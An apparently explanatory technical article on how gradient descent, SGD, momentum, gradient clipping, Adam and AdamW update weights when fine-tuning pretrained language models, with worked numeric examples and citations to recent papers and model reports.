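# Gradient descent, SGD and Adam in fine-tuning pretrained networks

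## What an optimiser does when a pretrained network is fine-tuned

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights and written here as θ. Training changes these numbers step by step to make the network better at some task, and the optimiser is the rule that determines each change. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. People who fine-tune language models mostly use an optimiser called AdamW, but much of the mathematical theory of training is about gradient descent, which is older and simpler. The two optimisers can produce different weights even when they start from the same network and use the same data.

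### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss, L(θ), is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over many tokens. The gradient, g, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases and the others stay fixed.

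Backpropagation computes the gradient, which is a list of the loss's slopes with respect to each parameter. It works backwards from the loss through the network's layers and finds every slope in one pass, which takes a few times as much computation as running the network forwards. Finding the slopes by nudging each of several billion parameters in turn would take several billion runs. An optimiser then turns the gradient into a change of the weights. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimisers for language models, defines an optimiser as an update map that takes the current parameters, the latest gradient and a "state", and returns the new parameters. The state is whatever record the optimiser keeps of earlier gradients. Gradient descent keeps no state, while AdamW keeps two extra numbers for every parameter.

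An example with one parameter shows how gradient descent works. Suppose the loss is L(θ) = (θ − 3)² and θ starts at 5, where the slope is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4. Gradient descent subtracts from θ the slope times a small factor, the learning rate η. With η = 0.1, θ moves from 5 to 4.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. The slope at 4.6 is 3.2, so the next step is shorter, and the steps keep shrinking as θ approaches 3.

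Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as θ changes. In the example it is 2 everywhere. If the loss is ten times steeper, L(θ) = 10(θ − 3)², the curvature is 20. At θ = 5 the slope is then 40, and a step with the same learning rate of 0.1 moves the parameter to 1, which is just as far from the minimum on the other side. The next step moves it back to 5, and it keeps alternating between the two values. With any larger learning rate the loss grows. Curvature therefore limits how large the learning rate can be in gradient descent. In a real network curvature is a matrix, the Hessian H, and it can differ by orders of magnitude between directions, so a single learning rate may be too large along some directions and too small to make useful progress along others.

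### Batches, steps and epochs

Computing the gradient over a whole dataset for every update would take a lot of computation, so in practice the training program estimates it from a small random set of examples, called a batch. One update is a step, and one pass through the dataset is an epoch. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, describes a typical run, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters, for one epoch of 61,184 examples. With a batch size of 128, the run took 478 steps of AdamW, whereas gradient descent on the full dataset would have taken one step. Each of eight graphics processors handled one example at a time and added up sixteen gradients before each update, which makes 8 × 16 = 128. The batch size is the number of examples used for one update, even if fewer are in memory at once.

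### Pretraining and the kinds of fine-tuning

Pretraining starts from random parameters and trains the network to predict the next token in a large body of text. Nvidia pretrained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a language model with 120 billion parameters, on 25 trillion tokens in batches of about 25 million, which took roughly a million steps.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining but different data. Each example pairs an input with the desired output, such as a question with a good answer, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

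Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a network without example answers to imitate. The network generates several answers to a problem and a program scores each one, for instance by comparing the final number with the known result or by running unit tests on code. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, describes checks of this sort and an update based on the difference between each answer's reward and the average reward for the same problem. The update makes answers that score above the average more probable. The training data are the network's own outputs, which change as its parameters change, so there is no fixed dataset on which to compute a full-batch gradient.

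LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way of choosing which numbers to train, so it still needs an optimiser to update them, although papers sometimes plot it on the same chart as AdamW and Muon as if it were a rival to them. It freezes each large weight matrix W, adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096 and thin matrices of rank 64, this means training about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 3%. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found that LoRA recovered a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on held-out data while training between 3.1% and 12.6% of the parameters.

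### What sets fine-tuning apart

A pretrained network is already good at most of what its new task requires, so its parameters don't need to change much, and developers lower the learning rate accordingly. *PACE* (2026), which describes a model for images and text, lists AdamW settings for four successive stages: pretraining, a middle stage, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The peak learning rate falls from 8 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining to 1 × 10⁻⁵ in reinforcement learning, and the number of steps falls from 250,000 to 46,000, then 19,000, then 2,000.

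Many fine-tuning runs are far shorter than that. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for one epoch with batches of 8 to 64, or about 80 to 625 steps. A theorem about where gradient descent ends up after infinitely many steps applies only weakly to a run of 80. People with little data are also tempted to repeat it, but in the same experiments, training beyond about two epochs worsened loss on held-out data, did not improve task quality, and made the models less reliable at following general instructions. Some fine-tuning runs use much more data. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) reports supervised fine-tuning on 45 billion tokens, which works out to about 11,000 steps.

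Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, treat supervised fine-tuning as a trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting what pretraining taught. The curvature of the old loss explains why an optimiser can affect forgetting. If pretraining left the single parameter of the earlier example at 5, the exact minimum of the old loss, and the new task pulls it towards 3, a very small move barely raises the old loss because its slope at the minimum is zero. A larger move raises it by about half the curvature times the square of the distance. For the move from 5 to 4.6, the increase is 0.16 if the curvature is 2, and 1.6 if it is 20. A network can move in billions of directions, and the old loss curves gently in some and sharply in others. Two optimisers may therefore lower the new loss by the same amount along different routes, but raise the old loss by different amounts.

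### The main rules and who uses them

Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed gradient descent in 1847. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed that a similar procedure can converge using noisy measurements if its steps shrink at a suitable rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is based on their work. Momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running average of past ones, dates from the 1960s. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam in 2014. It divides the running average of gradients by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which gives each parameter its own step size. In 2017 Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced AdamW, which applies weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, separately from the gradient-based update. Keller Jordan and colleagues designed Muon for weight matrices in 2024. It makes the momentum of each matrix approximately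 orthogonal, which evens out the strength of the update across the matrix's directions.

AdamW remains the usual choice. Ranganath calls it the reference optimiser for most current language model training. Among Nvidia's recent reports, *Nemotron 3 Super* used it for pretraining, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) for every stage of supervised fine-tuning, and *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* for both continued pretraining and fine-tuning.

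Several of the largest open models are now trained with Muon. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip, used Muon for supervised fine-tuning, and recommends it to others who fine-tune the model. For the model's successor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, Kimi (2026) describes a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately (attention heads are the parallel units through which the network relates tokens to one another). DeepSeek also used Muon to pretrain the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on 32 to 33 trillion tokens.

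Models described as "trained with Muon" nearly always use another optimiser for some of their weights, however. DeepSeek-V4 kept AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer and the normalisation weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a third, momentum-based rule for the embeddings and output layer, chiefly to save memory, and keeps AdamW for the normalisation weights, biases and scaling factors. Among smaller projects, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, adopted Muon plus AdamW after a pilot on 25 billion tokens. With the combination, the size of the gradient fluctuated less than half as much from step to step as with AdamW alone (0.077 against 0.191 on the paper's measure).

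None of these recipes uses gradient descent or SGD. They come from developers who publish their methods, so they don't show what closed laboratories do.

Most open models were pretrained with Adam, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning should use the same optimiser as pretraining. That paper and Liu and colleagues both found that switching made results worse, while Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, found little effect on final benchmark scores once they had tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimisers. For reinforcement learning, *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the answer depends heavily on the learning rate and on how much room for improvement the task still offers.

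### Three meanings of "SGD"

The literature uses the name SGD for at least three procedures. Some theoretical papers use it loosely for gradient descent on the full dataset, which involves no randomness. Strictly, it means descent in which each step uses a gradient estimated from a random batch. Many experimental papers use it for this second procedure with momentum added, often without mentioning the momentum in the main text. PyTorch, the standard library for this work, makes the confusion easy because its SGD class applies whatever gradient the program supplies, whether from one example or a million, and momentum is an optional setting that is off by default.

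The differences are large enough to make a comparison misleading. Full-batch descent from a given starting point follows one fixed path, whereas minibatch steps deviate from it. Momentum in its common form, with a coefficient of 0.9, makes the steps up to ten times longer when successive gradients agree, so the networks in two papers that both report "SGD with learning rate 0.01" may have changed at very different speeds. From here on, "gradient descent" means the full-batch rule, "SGD" means minibatch steps without momentum, and "SGD with momentum" is always written in full.

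### Choosing a rule and judging a theory

Choosing and setting an optimiser for a fine-tuning run is largely an empirical matter. It depends on which rule does better on the new task after equal tuning effort, how much each one degrades the network's existing abilities, and whether it fits in memory. Ranganath calculates that AdamW's two running averages alone take about 8 gigabytes per billion parameters at full precision, which is enough to rule it out on some hardware.

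A reader may also want to know whether a theoretical result, such as a proof that fine-tuning on one kind of example must also change the network's behaviour on another, holds for a model that somebody actually trained. Such proofs commonly assume gradient descent, whose step is exactly proportional to the gradient. The steps of AdamW and Muon generally are not. If the proof relies only on a small step lowering the loss, it has a fair chance of still holding with a different optimiser. If it relies on the step being proportional to the gradient, it does not cover AdamW, and someone has to rework the proof or test the result experimentally.

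## Computing a step of gradient descent and SGD

Gradient descent changes the weights by the rule θ ← θ − ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss on the whole dataset. The rule depends on two choices, the learning rate η and how to measure the distance between two settings of the weights. The second choice becomes visible only when one derives the rule.

### Deriving the update

The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights. For a small change Δ, the loss is approximately L(θ) + g·Δ, where g·Δ multiplies each slope by the change in its parameter and adds up the products. This approximation is a tilted plane with no lowest point, so minimising it alone would send the weights off to infinity. The remedy is to add a penalty for moving far, and to choose the Δ that minimises

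g·Δ + (1/2η)‖Δ‖²

where ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. The derivative of this expression with respect to Δ is g + Δ/η. It is zero when Δ = −ηg, which is the gradient descent step. A small η means a heavy penalty and therefore a short step.

The penalty is a squared Euclidean distance. *Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (2024) points out that the phrase "a small step" in the gradient direction leaves unstated the assumption that distance is Euclidean. Euclidean distance counts a change of 0.01 in one weight the same as a change of 0.01 in any other, even if the two changes affect the network's output differently.

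Measuring the size of the step with a different distance gives a different optimiser. In *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) penalise the square of the largest single change instead, and the best Δ then moves every parameter by the same amount, using only the sign of each slope. If the gradient is (100, 1), gradient descent moves the first parameter a hundred times as far as the second, whereas sign descent moves both equally. Each follows the steepest descent for its own distance, so the textbook statement that the negative gradient is the direction of steepest descent holds for Euclidean distance, as *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) also notes.

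### How large a step can be

The tilted plane leaves out curvature. Suppose the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, is nowhere greater than ℓ. Then one step of gradient descent satisfies

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηℓ/2)‖g‖²

This is the descent lemma. Under the linear approximation, the loss decreases by η‖g‖², and curvature can add back at most ½ℓη²‖g‖². The first term is proportional to η and the second to η², so the guaranteed decrease is greatest at η = 1/ℓ and vanishes at η = 2/ℓ. At any learning rate below 2/ℓ, the loss must fall at every step until the gradient is zero. *Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) starts from this lemma and studies what happens when its condition on the learning rate fails.

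For a quadratic loss, the limit is exact. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) works out that, with one parameter and curvature a, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. At η = 2/a the factor is −1, which is why the earlier one-parameter example with curvature 20 kept alternating at η = 0.1. At larger η, the error grows. *Product-Stability* (2026) restates the classical result that gradient descent moves away from a minimum sharper than 2/η even from a starting point arbitrarily near it.

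In a real network the sharpness changes as the weights move, so nobody can fix ℓ in advance. Long full-batch runs tend to end up right at the limit.

### One steep direction and one shallow one

In this example, gradient descent minimizes the loss L = ½(100x² + y²) starting from (1, 1), where the loss is 50.5. The curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, so the sharpness is 100 and the learning rate η must stay below 0.02 for the steps to converge. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 100η and y by 1 − η.

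At η = 0.01 the factor for x is zero, so the error in x vanishes in one step. The factor for y is 0.99, so y needs about 458 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. At η = 0.021 the factor for x is −1.1, so x goes through 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331, and the loss rises to 61 after one step and 337 after ten, even though y still shrinks by 2.1% a step. The steep direction sets the largest usable learning rate, which limits how fast the shallow direction can converge.

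Such a loss is called ill-conditioned. The condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, measures how severe the problem is, and here it is 100. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) shows that the best fixed learning rate for a quadratic is 2 divided by the sum of the largest and smallest curvatures. Here that is 2/101, or about 0.0198, just under the limit. Both errors then shrink by a factor of 99/101 per step and reach 1% after about 230 steps, so even the best fixed rate only halves the number of steps.

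Rescaling x to u = 10x removes the difficulty. The loss becomes ½(u² + y²), the curvature is 1 in both directions, and gradient descent with η = 1 reaches the minimum in one step, although only the units of x have changed. Gradient descent is sensitive to units because its Euclidean penalty on the step depends on them. A preconditioner is a matrix that makes this kind of correction inside the optimiser. Adam estimates its preconditioner from past gradients, and its steps on the same quadratic look quite different from those of gradient descent.

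*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard guarantee for a loss whose curvature lies between two positive bounds everywhere. With η = 1/ℓ, each step reduces the excess loss by at least a fraction 1/κ. Network losses do not meet the curvature condition, so the guarantee does not carry over to them directly, and a small gradient does not prove that the weights are near the best solution.

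Much theoretical work avoids the learning rate by studying gradient flow, the limit in which η goes to zero and the number of steps grows to match. In the example, x then decays as e^(−100t) and y as e^(−t), where t is the number of steps times η. The problem is still ill-conditioned, but there is no longer a learning rate above which training diverges, so a theorem about gradient flow needs an extra argument before it applies to large steps.

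### Estimating the gradient from a batch

SGD uses the same update but averages g over a random batch of B examples. Suppose a dataset has four examples whose gradients for one parameter are 4, 2, −1 and 3. The full gradient for that parameter is their mean, 2.

With B = 1, the estimate is one of the four numbers, each with probability ¼, so on average it is 2. With B = 2, there are six possible batches, whose means are 3, 1.5, 3.5, 0.5, 2.5 and 1, and these also average 2. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average is 2 for any batch size, because every example is equally likely to be in the batch. A single estimate can still be far from 2. With B = 1, a quarter of the steps move this parameter in the wrong direction, because one of the four examples has a negative gradient.

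The variance, or average squared error, measures how far off the estimates usually are. The four gradients differ from their mean by 2, 0, −3 and 1, so for a single example the variance is (4 + 0 + 9 + 1)/4 = 3.5. Averaging B independent draws divides the variance by B. Independent draws can pick the same example twice. Training programs normally avoid this by shuffling the data and working through it, which lowers the variance further.

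| Batch size | Variance, repeats allowed | Variance, no repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0 |

If examples are drawn without repeats, a batch of four is the whole dataset, so SGD becomes gradient descent. *On the Batch Size Selection in Stochastic Gradient Methods Using No-Replacement Sampling* (2025) proves this in general. *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) explains that the difference between the two columns matters only when the batch is a large part of the data, so it is negligible for ordinary fine-tuning. For example, with batches of 128 from 61,184 examples, drawing without repeats lowers the variance by about 0.2%.

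The typical error is the square root of the variance. Quadrupling the batch therefore quadruples the computation per step but only halves the error.

### Noise near a minimum

Far from a minimum the gradient is large and the batch error hardly matters. Close to it the full gradient shrinks towards zero while the batch error generally does not, and the weights keep jittering. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019) calculates the result for a quadratic with constant noise. In a direction with curvature h, where single-example gradients have variance c, the expected excess loss settles at

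ηc / (2B(2 − ηh))

If the gradient noise in the example has a variance of 3.5 in both directions, then with B = 1 and η = 0.01 the loss settles at about 0.026, with 0.0175 from x and 0.0088 from y. Increasing the batch size to four cuts this total to a quarter. Keeping B = 1 and lowering the learning rate to 0.001 cuts it to 0.0018, but y then needs about 4,600 steps instead of 458 to fall to 1% of its starting value.

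A learning rate schedule avoids having to choose between speed and accuracy by starting with a high rate, which moves the weights quickly, and lowering it later, which reduces the jitter. In the classical theory, the learning rates must add up to infinity, so that the weights can travel any distance, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the total noise stays bounded. Rates proportional to 1/t satisfy both conditions. In *SGD*, Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019) prove rules for when to switch from a constant rate to a decreasing one. Fine-tuning runs have a fixed length, and their schedules usually lower the rate to near zero along a straight line or a cosine curve.

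SGD can still converge with a constant learning rate if the network can fit every example perfectly, because each example's gradient is then zero at the minimum and the noise disappears there. Language models rarely come close to a perfect fit in one epoch, because many texts can continue in several reasonable ways and the gradients of different examples keep pointing in different directions.

Noise can also lower the stability limit. *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) analyses SGD on a quadratic where the noise grows with the distance from the minimum, so a large error produces noisier steps, which may enlarge it. The largest stable learning rate is then at most 2B divided by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. For the two-parameter example, the paper's exact condition gives a limit of about 0.0067 for B = 1 and 0.018 for B = 16, against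 0.02 for the full gradient. A network has so many directions that the trace can be far larger than the sharpness, so for small batches the limit may depend more on B than on 2/sharpness.

The noisy quadratic is a crude but useful model of a network. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) builds a loss-prediction method on it and reports that the quadratic qualitatively matches how real training responds to changes in batch size.

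### Momentum

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. The documentation of PyTorch's *SGD* gives the rule in this form:

b ← βb + g
θ ← θ − ηb

The buffer b stores a weighted sum of past gradients, with one extra number per parameter. The coefficient β, usually 0.9, determines how quickly old gradients fade. If the gradient stays constant, b grows towards g/(1 − β), so steps become ten times longer at β = 0.9. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the effective learning rate as η/(1 − β). Other programs multiply g by 1 − β before adding it, which makes b a weighted average. At β = 0.9, a learning rate copied from one kind of program to the other will be off by a factor of ten.

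Momentum damps the oscillations in this example. At η = 0.021 plain gradient descent diverged because x changed sign at every step and overshot by more each time. Successive gradients along x therefore point in opposite directions and partly cancel in the momentum buffer. With β = 0.9 and the same learning rate, x runs 1, −1.1, −0.68, 1.13, 0.39 and decays toward 0. Along y the gradients point in the same direction, so they accumulate in the buffer. Both errors stay below 1% of their starting size after about 95 steps.

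Momentum raises the stability limit from 2/sharpness to (2 + 2β)/sharpness, which is 0.038 here. The Nesterov variant, a PyTorch option that in effect measures the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, has a lower limit than plain gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues derive this limit as (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β) divided by the sharpness, which is 0.0136 for β = 0.9.

With the best choice of both η and β, momentum in effect replaces the condition number by its square root. Goh's formulas give η = 0.033 and β = 0.67 for the example. Each error eventually shrinks by a factor of 9/11 per step, and both are below 1% after 45 steps, compared with 230 for the best plain gradient descent. However, the loss first climbs from 50.5 to about 687 at the fourth step, because these settings optimise only the long-run speed. They would be a poor choice for a pretrained network that large early changes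 to the weights could damage.

Noise reduces the benefit of momentum because the buffer accumulates batch errors along with gradients. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* finds that momentum speeds up the approach but raises the level at which the loss settles, so it helps most with large batches. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of language data, where the condition number is the frequency of the most common token divided by that of the rarest. When this ratio is 10,000, its formulas for large batches predict that SGD needs about 2,500 steps to reduce the loss by a factor of 2.7, compared with about 25 with tuned momentum. Momentum also raises the batch size up to which extra examples are worth the added computation, by as much as a factor of 100.

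### Gradient clipping

Many training scripts clip the gradient when it is too long. They compute its length ‖g‖ over all parameters, and if that exceeds a threshold c, often 1, they multiply g by c/‖g‖. The direction stays the same, and no step of plain SGD can be longer than ηc. PyTorch's SGD does not clip gradients, so the script has to do it before calling the optimiser. A reader cannot tell from "SGD, learning rate 0.01" alone whether the script clipped the gradient.

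Clipping protects a run against an occasional batch with an unusually large gradient. If the gradient is longer than the threshold most of the time, however, clipping changes the algorithm, because every clipped step has the same length regardless of the gradient's size. In the example, the first gradient has a length of 100. With c = 1 and η = 0.01, the first step moves x from 1 to 0.99 instead of to 0, and x needs about a hundred steps to cover the distance that one unclipped step covered.

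Clipping can also hide a learning rate that is too high. At η = 0.021 with clipping, x decreases steadily and then bounces between roughly 0.01 and −0.01 indefinitely instead of diverging. Within that range, each step multiplies x by −1.1, which moves it outwards. Beyond the range, the clipped step brings it back.

With batches, clipping also biases the gradient estimate. Clipping the single-example gradients 4, 2, −1 and 3 at a threshold of 2 gives 2, 2, −1 and 2. Their mean is 1.25, while the full gradient is 2. The expected step is no longer η times the full gradient, so a proof that relies on this property does not cover the run, even if the paper calls the optimiser plain SGD. The figure to look for is the share of steps on which clipping was active, but papers seldom report it.

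### Reading the loss curve

| Failure | What the loss does | In the example | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Rises faster and faster | η = 0.021: from 50.5 to 337 in ten steps | Lower η |
| Stalling | Drops quickly, then creeps down smoothly | η = 0.01: from 50.5 to 0.49 in one step, then about 2% less per step | Momentum or a preconditioner |
| Noise floor | Levels off and jitters | η = 0.01, B = 1: hovers around 0.026 | Lower η late in the run, or enlarge the batch |
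| Instability under clipping | Levels off while clipping stays active | η = 0.021, c = 1: stays near 0.005 | Lower η |

Divergence may take a while to show, particularly in fine-tuning, where the weights may already be close to a minimum along the steep directions. If the example starts at x = 0.001 and y = 1 with η = 0.021, the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.15 over 33 steps before rising. The error in x grows by 10% a step throughout, but is at first too small to affect the loss noticeably. Cohen and colleagues saw the same delay in a small image classifier, whose loss spiked about 215 steps after the sharpness crossed the limit. The classifier then recovered, which a quadratic cannot do, so a single spike does not prove that a run has failed.

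A run can look finished when it has stalled or when noise is keeping the loss from falling further. Lowering the learning rate distinguishes the two cases. A loss held up by noise soon drops to a new level, while a stalled loss falls even more slowly than before. This is best measured on a fixed set of held-out examples, because every batch in a one-epoch run contains new text, some of it harder to predict than the rest, so the training loss would fluctuate even if the weights did not change.

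## Computing a step of Adam and AdamW

To compute a step, Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. As a result, a parameter whose gradients are always near 100 moves about as far as one whose gradients are always near 1. AdamW differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay.

### The update, line by line

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, start with m = 0 and v = 0 and compute five lines at each step t = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

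m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²  
m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ)  
v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)  
θ ← θ − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Every line applies to each parameter separately, so g² is the square of that parameter's gradient. The first line is momentum in its weighted-average form, and its result m, the first moment, estimates the recent average gradient. The second line averages the squares, so v, the second moment, measures how large the gradients are regardless of sign. The next two lines correct both averages for having started at zero, and the last line changes the weights. The constant ε prevents division by zero.

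Kingma and Ba suggest η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, and PyTorch uses the same β values by default. Developers of large language models usually lower β₂ to 0.95. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026) gives GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek as examples. With the lower β₂, v averages squared gradients over roughly the last 20 steps instead of the last 1,000.

### Why the averages need correcting

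Suppose the gradient is always 1. After one step, m is 0.1 and v is 0.001, although both should be 1. After t steps, m is 1 − β₁ᵗ and v is 1 − β₂ᵗ, so dividing m and v by these respective factors gives exactly 1 at every step. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) works through the same case and notes that at β₂ = 0.999 the uncorrected v takes on the order of 1,000 steps to settle.

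Because v builds up from zero more slowly than m, leaving out the correction makes the steps too long. With a constant gradient, the first step would be 3.2 times η, the twelfth 6.6 times and the hundredth still 3.2 times, so every step in an 80-step fine-tuning run would be at least three times η. Kingma and Ba found that training without the correction often diverged when β₂ was close to 1.

*In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports that the bias correction hardly affected the final result of pretraining language models with 160 million parameters. But those runs lasted about 6,100 steps, which left plenty of time to recover from a poor start.

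### Two steps by hand

The table shows the effect of the division for the loss L = ½(100x² + y²), on which gradient descent with η = 0.021 diverged. The calculation starts from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and leaves out ε because it is too small to matter here.

| | x, step 1 | y, step 1 | x, step 2 | y, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 100 | 1 | 90 | 0.9 |
| m | 10 | 0.1 | 18 | 0.18 |
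| v | 10 | 0.001 | 18.09 | 0.001809 |
| m̂ | 100 | 1 | 94.74 | 0.9474 |
| v̂ | 10,000 | 1 | 9,050 | 0.9050 |
| Distance moved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0996 | 0.0996 |
| New value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8004 | 0.8004 |

On the first step, m̂ equals the gradient and √v̂ equals its absolute value. Their ratio is +1 or −1, so Adam's first step is sign descent. On the second step, the two averages combine gradients of 100 and 90. The square root of the average squared gradient is slightly larger than the average gradient, so the step is 0.0996 instead of 0.1. The hundredfold difference between the gradients of x and y has no effect on either step.

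The two coordinates stay equal from then on, and after 11 steps both are at about 0.005. Gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate needed about 230 steps to bring both below 0.01. The gradient at 0.005 is almost zero, but m still contains the large earlier gradients, so Adam's next step is 0.064 long and overshoots the minimum. The coordinates reach about −0.27 before they turn back. Adam can therefore take different steps from the same weights with the same gradient, depending on the earlier gradients. Like SGD, it needs a falling learning rate to settle.

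The example also suits Adam unusually well, because the steep and shallow directions line up with the two parameter axes. If the valley is rotated by 45 degrees, both parameters have a curvature of 50.5, and rescaling them separately cannot equalize the curvature of the steep and shallow directions. Zhang reports that Adam does worse than gradient descent on simple random quadratics, although it does better than SGD on language models.

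### Scale, noise and history

Multiplying the loss by 1,000 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 1,000, and the two factors cancel. The update changes only slightly, because ε stays the same. For the same reason, gradient clipping has almost no effect if it shrinks every gradient by the same factor.

Clipping can still protect v from a rare spike. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 1 for many steps, jumps to 100 for one step, and then returns to 1. Without clipping, the default settings give a step of 3.3η at the spike. The spike soon fades from m but much more slowly from v, so fifty steps later the parameter is still moving by only about a third of η per step.

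A parameter with a tiny gradient also moves by about η, provided the gradient keeps its sign. At a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, the step is 99% of η. It drops to half of η only when the gradient is near 10⁻⁸, the size of ε. When Orvieto and Gower varied ε between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) stayed between 21.6 and 21.9. It rose to 23.3 at ε = 10⁻³. These runs clipped the length of the whole gradient to at most 1, so with 160 million parameters the typical entry was at most about 8 × 10⁻⁵. An ε of 10⁻³ is then larger than √v̂ for nearly all parameters, so Adam divides by an almost constant number and behaves much like SGD with momentum.

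Gradients that fluctuate produce shorter steps. Orvieto and Gower show that, when β₁ = β₂ and ε is negligible, the length of Adam's step is exactly

η / √(1 + σ²/m²)

where σ² is a running estimate of the gradient's variance. The four single-example gradients used earlier, 4, 2, −1 and 3, have a mean of 2 and a variance of 3.5, which gives an average step of about 0.73η. If the mean were 0.02 with the same variance, the parameter would drift in the right direction by only about 0.01η per step. It would still jitter by much more than that, because the noise does not average out completely in m. With β₁ = 0.9 and gradients that are pure noise, the typical step is about 0.23η long in a random direction. Kingma and Ba regard the shortening as an advantage, since steps shrink by themselves near a minimum, where noise outweighs the gradient.

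They also describe η as an approximate limit on how far a parameter can move in one step. At the default settings, though, a gradient that follows a long run of zeros produces a step of 3.2η. In *Simple Convergence Proof of Adam From a Sign-like Descent Perspective*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2025) write the step as η · sign(m) · |m|/√v, and a constant in their theorem gives the largest possible value of |m|/√v. This maximum is 7.3 at the default settings, reached when gradients grow by 11% a step for a long time. With β₂ = 0.95, it is 1.17.

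Dividing by √v can even make the average step go in the wrong direction. Zhang discusses an example by Reddi and colleagues (2018) whose smallest version has three batches with gradients 3, −1 and −1. Their sum is positive, so θ should decrease. With β₁ = β₂ = 0, Adam is sign descent and takes one step down and two equal steps up, so θ increases. If β₂ is close to 1, v is nearly constant across the three batches, so the steps are nearly proportional to the gradients and θ decreases.

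Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, a condition that all the usual settings meet, there is a problem of this kind on which Adam ends at the worst allowed point. Zhang proved that if the problem is chosen before β₂, Adam gets close to a point of zero gradient when β₂ is large enough. The required β₂ rises with the number of batches in the dataset. Zhang therefore recommends raising β₂ when the batches are small and Adam performs poorly.

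### Weight decay in Adam and AdamW

Weight decay discourages large weights. L2 regularisation does this by adding λθ to the gradient, where λ sets the strength. The other way is to shrink the weights directly. For SGD the two are the same, because θ − η(g + λθ) equals (1 − ηλ)θ − ηg.

L2 regularization and weight decay differ for Adam, because a λθ term inside the gradient goes through both running averages. With λ = 0.1, the first gradients in the example become 100.1 and 1.1. The first step depends only on their signs, so both parameters still move from 1 to 0.9, and the λθ term has no effect on this step.

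On later steps the decay has some effect, but an uneven one. Suppose two parameters both have the value 1, and their gradients fluctuate around zero with typical sizes of 100 and 1. L2 regularisation adds 0.1 to both gradients. Adam then divides by about 100 for the first parameter and about 1 for the second, so the decay pulls the first towards zero by 0.001η per step and the second by 0.1η. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, identified this problem and proved that no choice of L2 coefficient makes the two methods equivalent when an optimiser scales parameters differently. Their AdamW keeps λθ out of m and v:

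θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Both parameters now decay by 0.1η per step. In the two-step example, AdamW's first step ends at 0.89 instead of 0.9.

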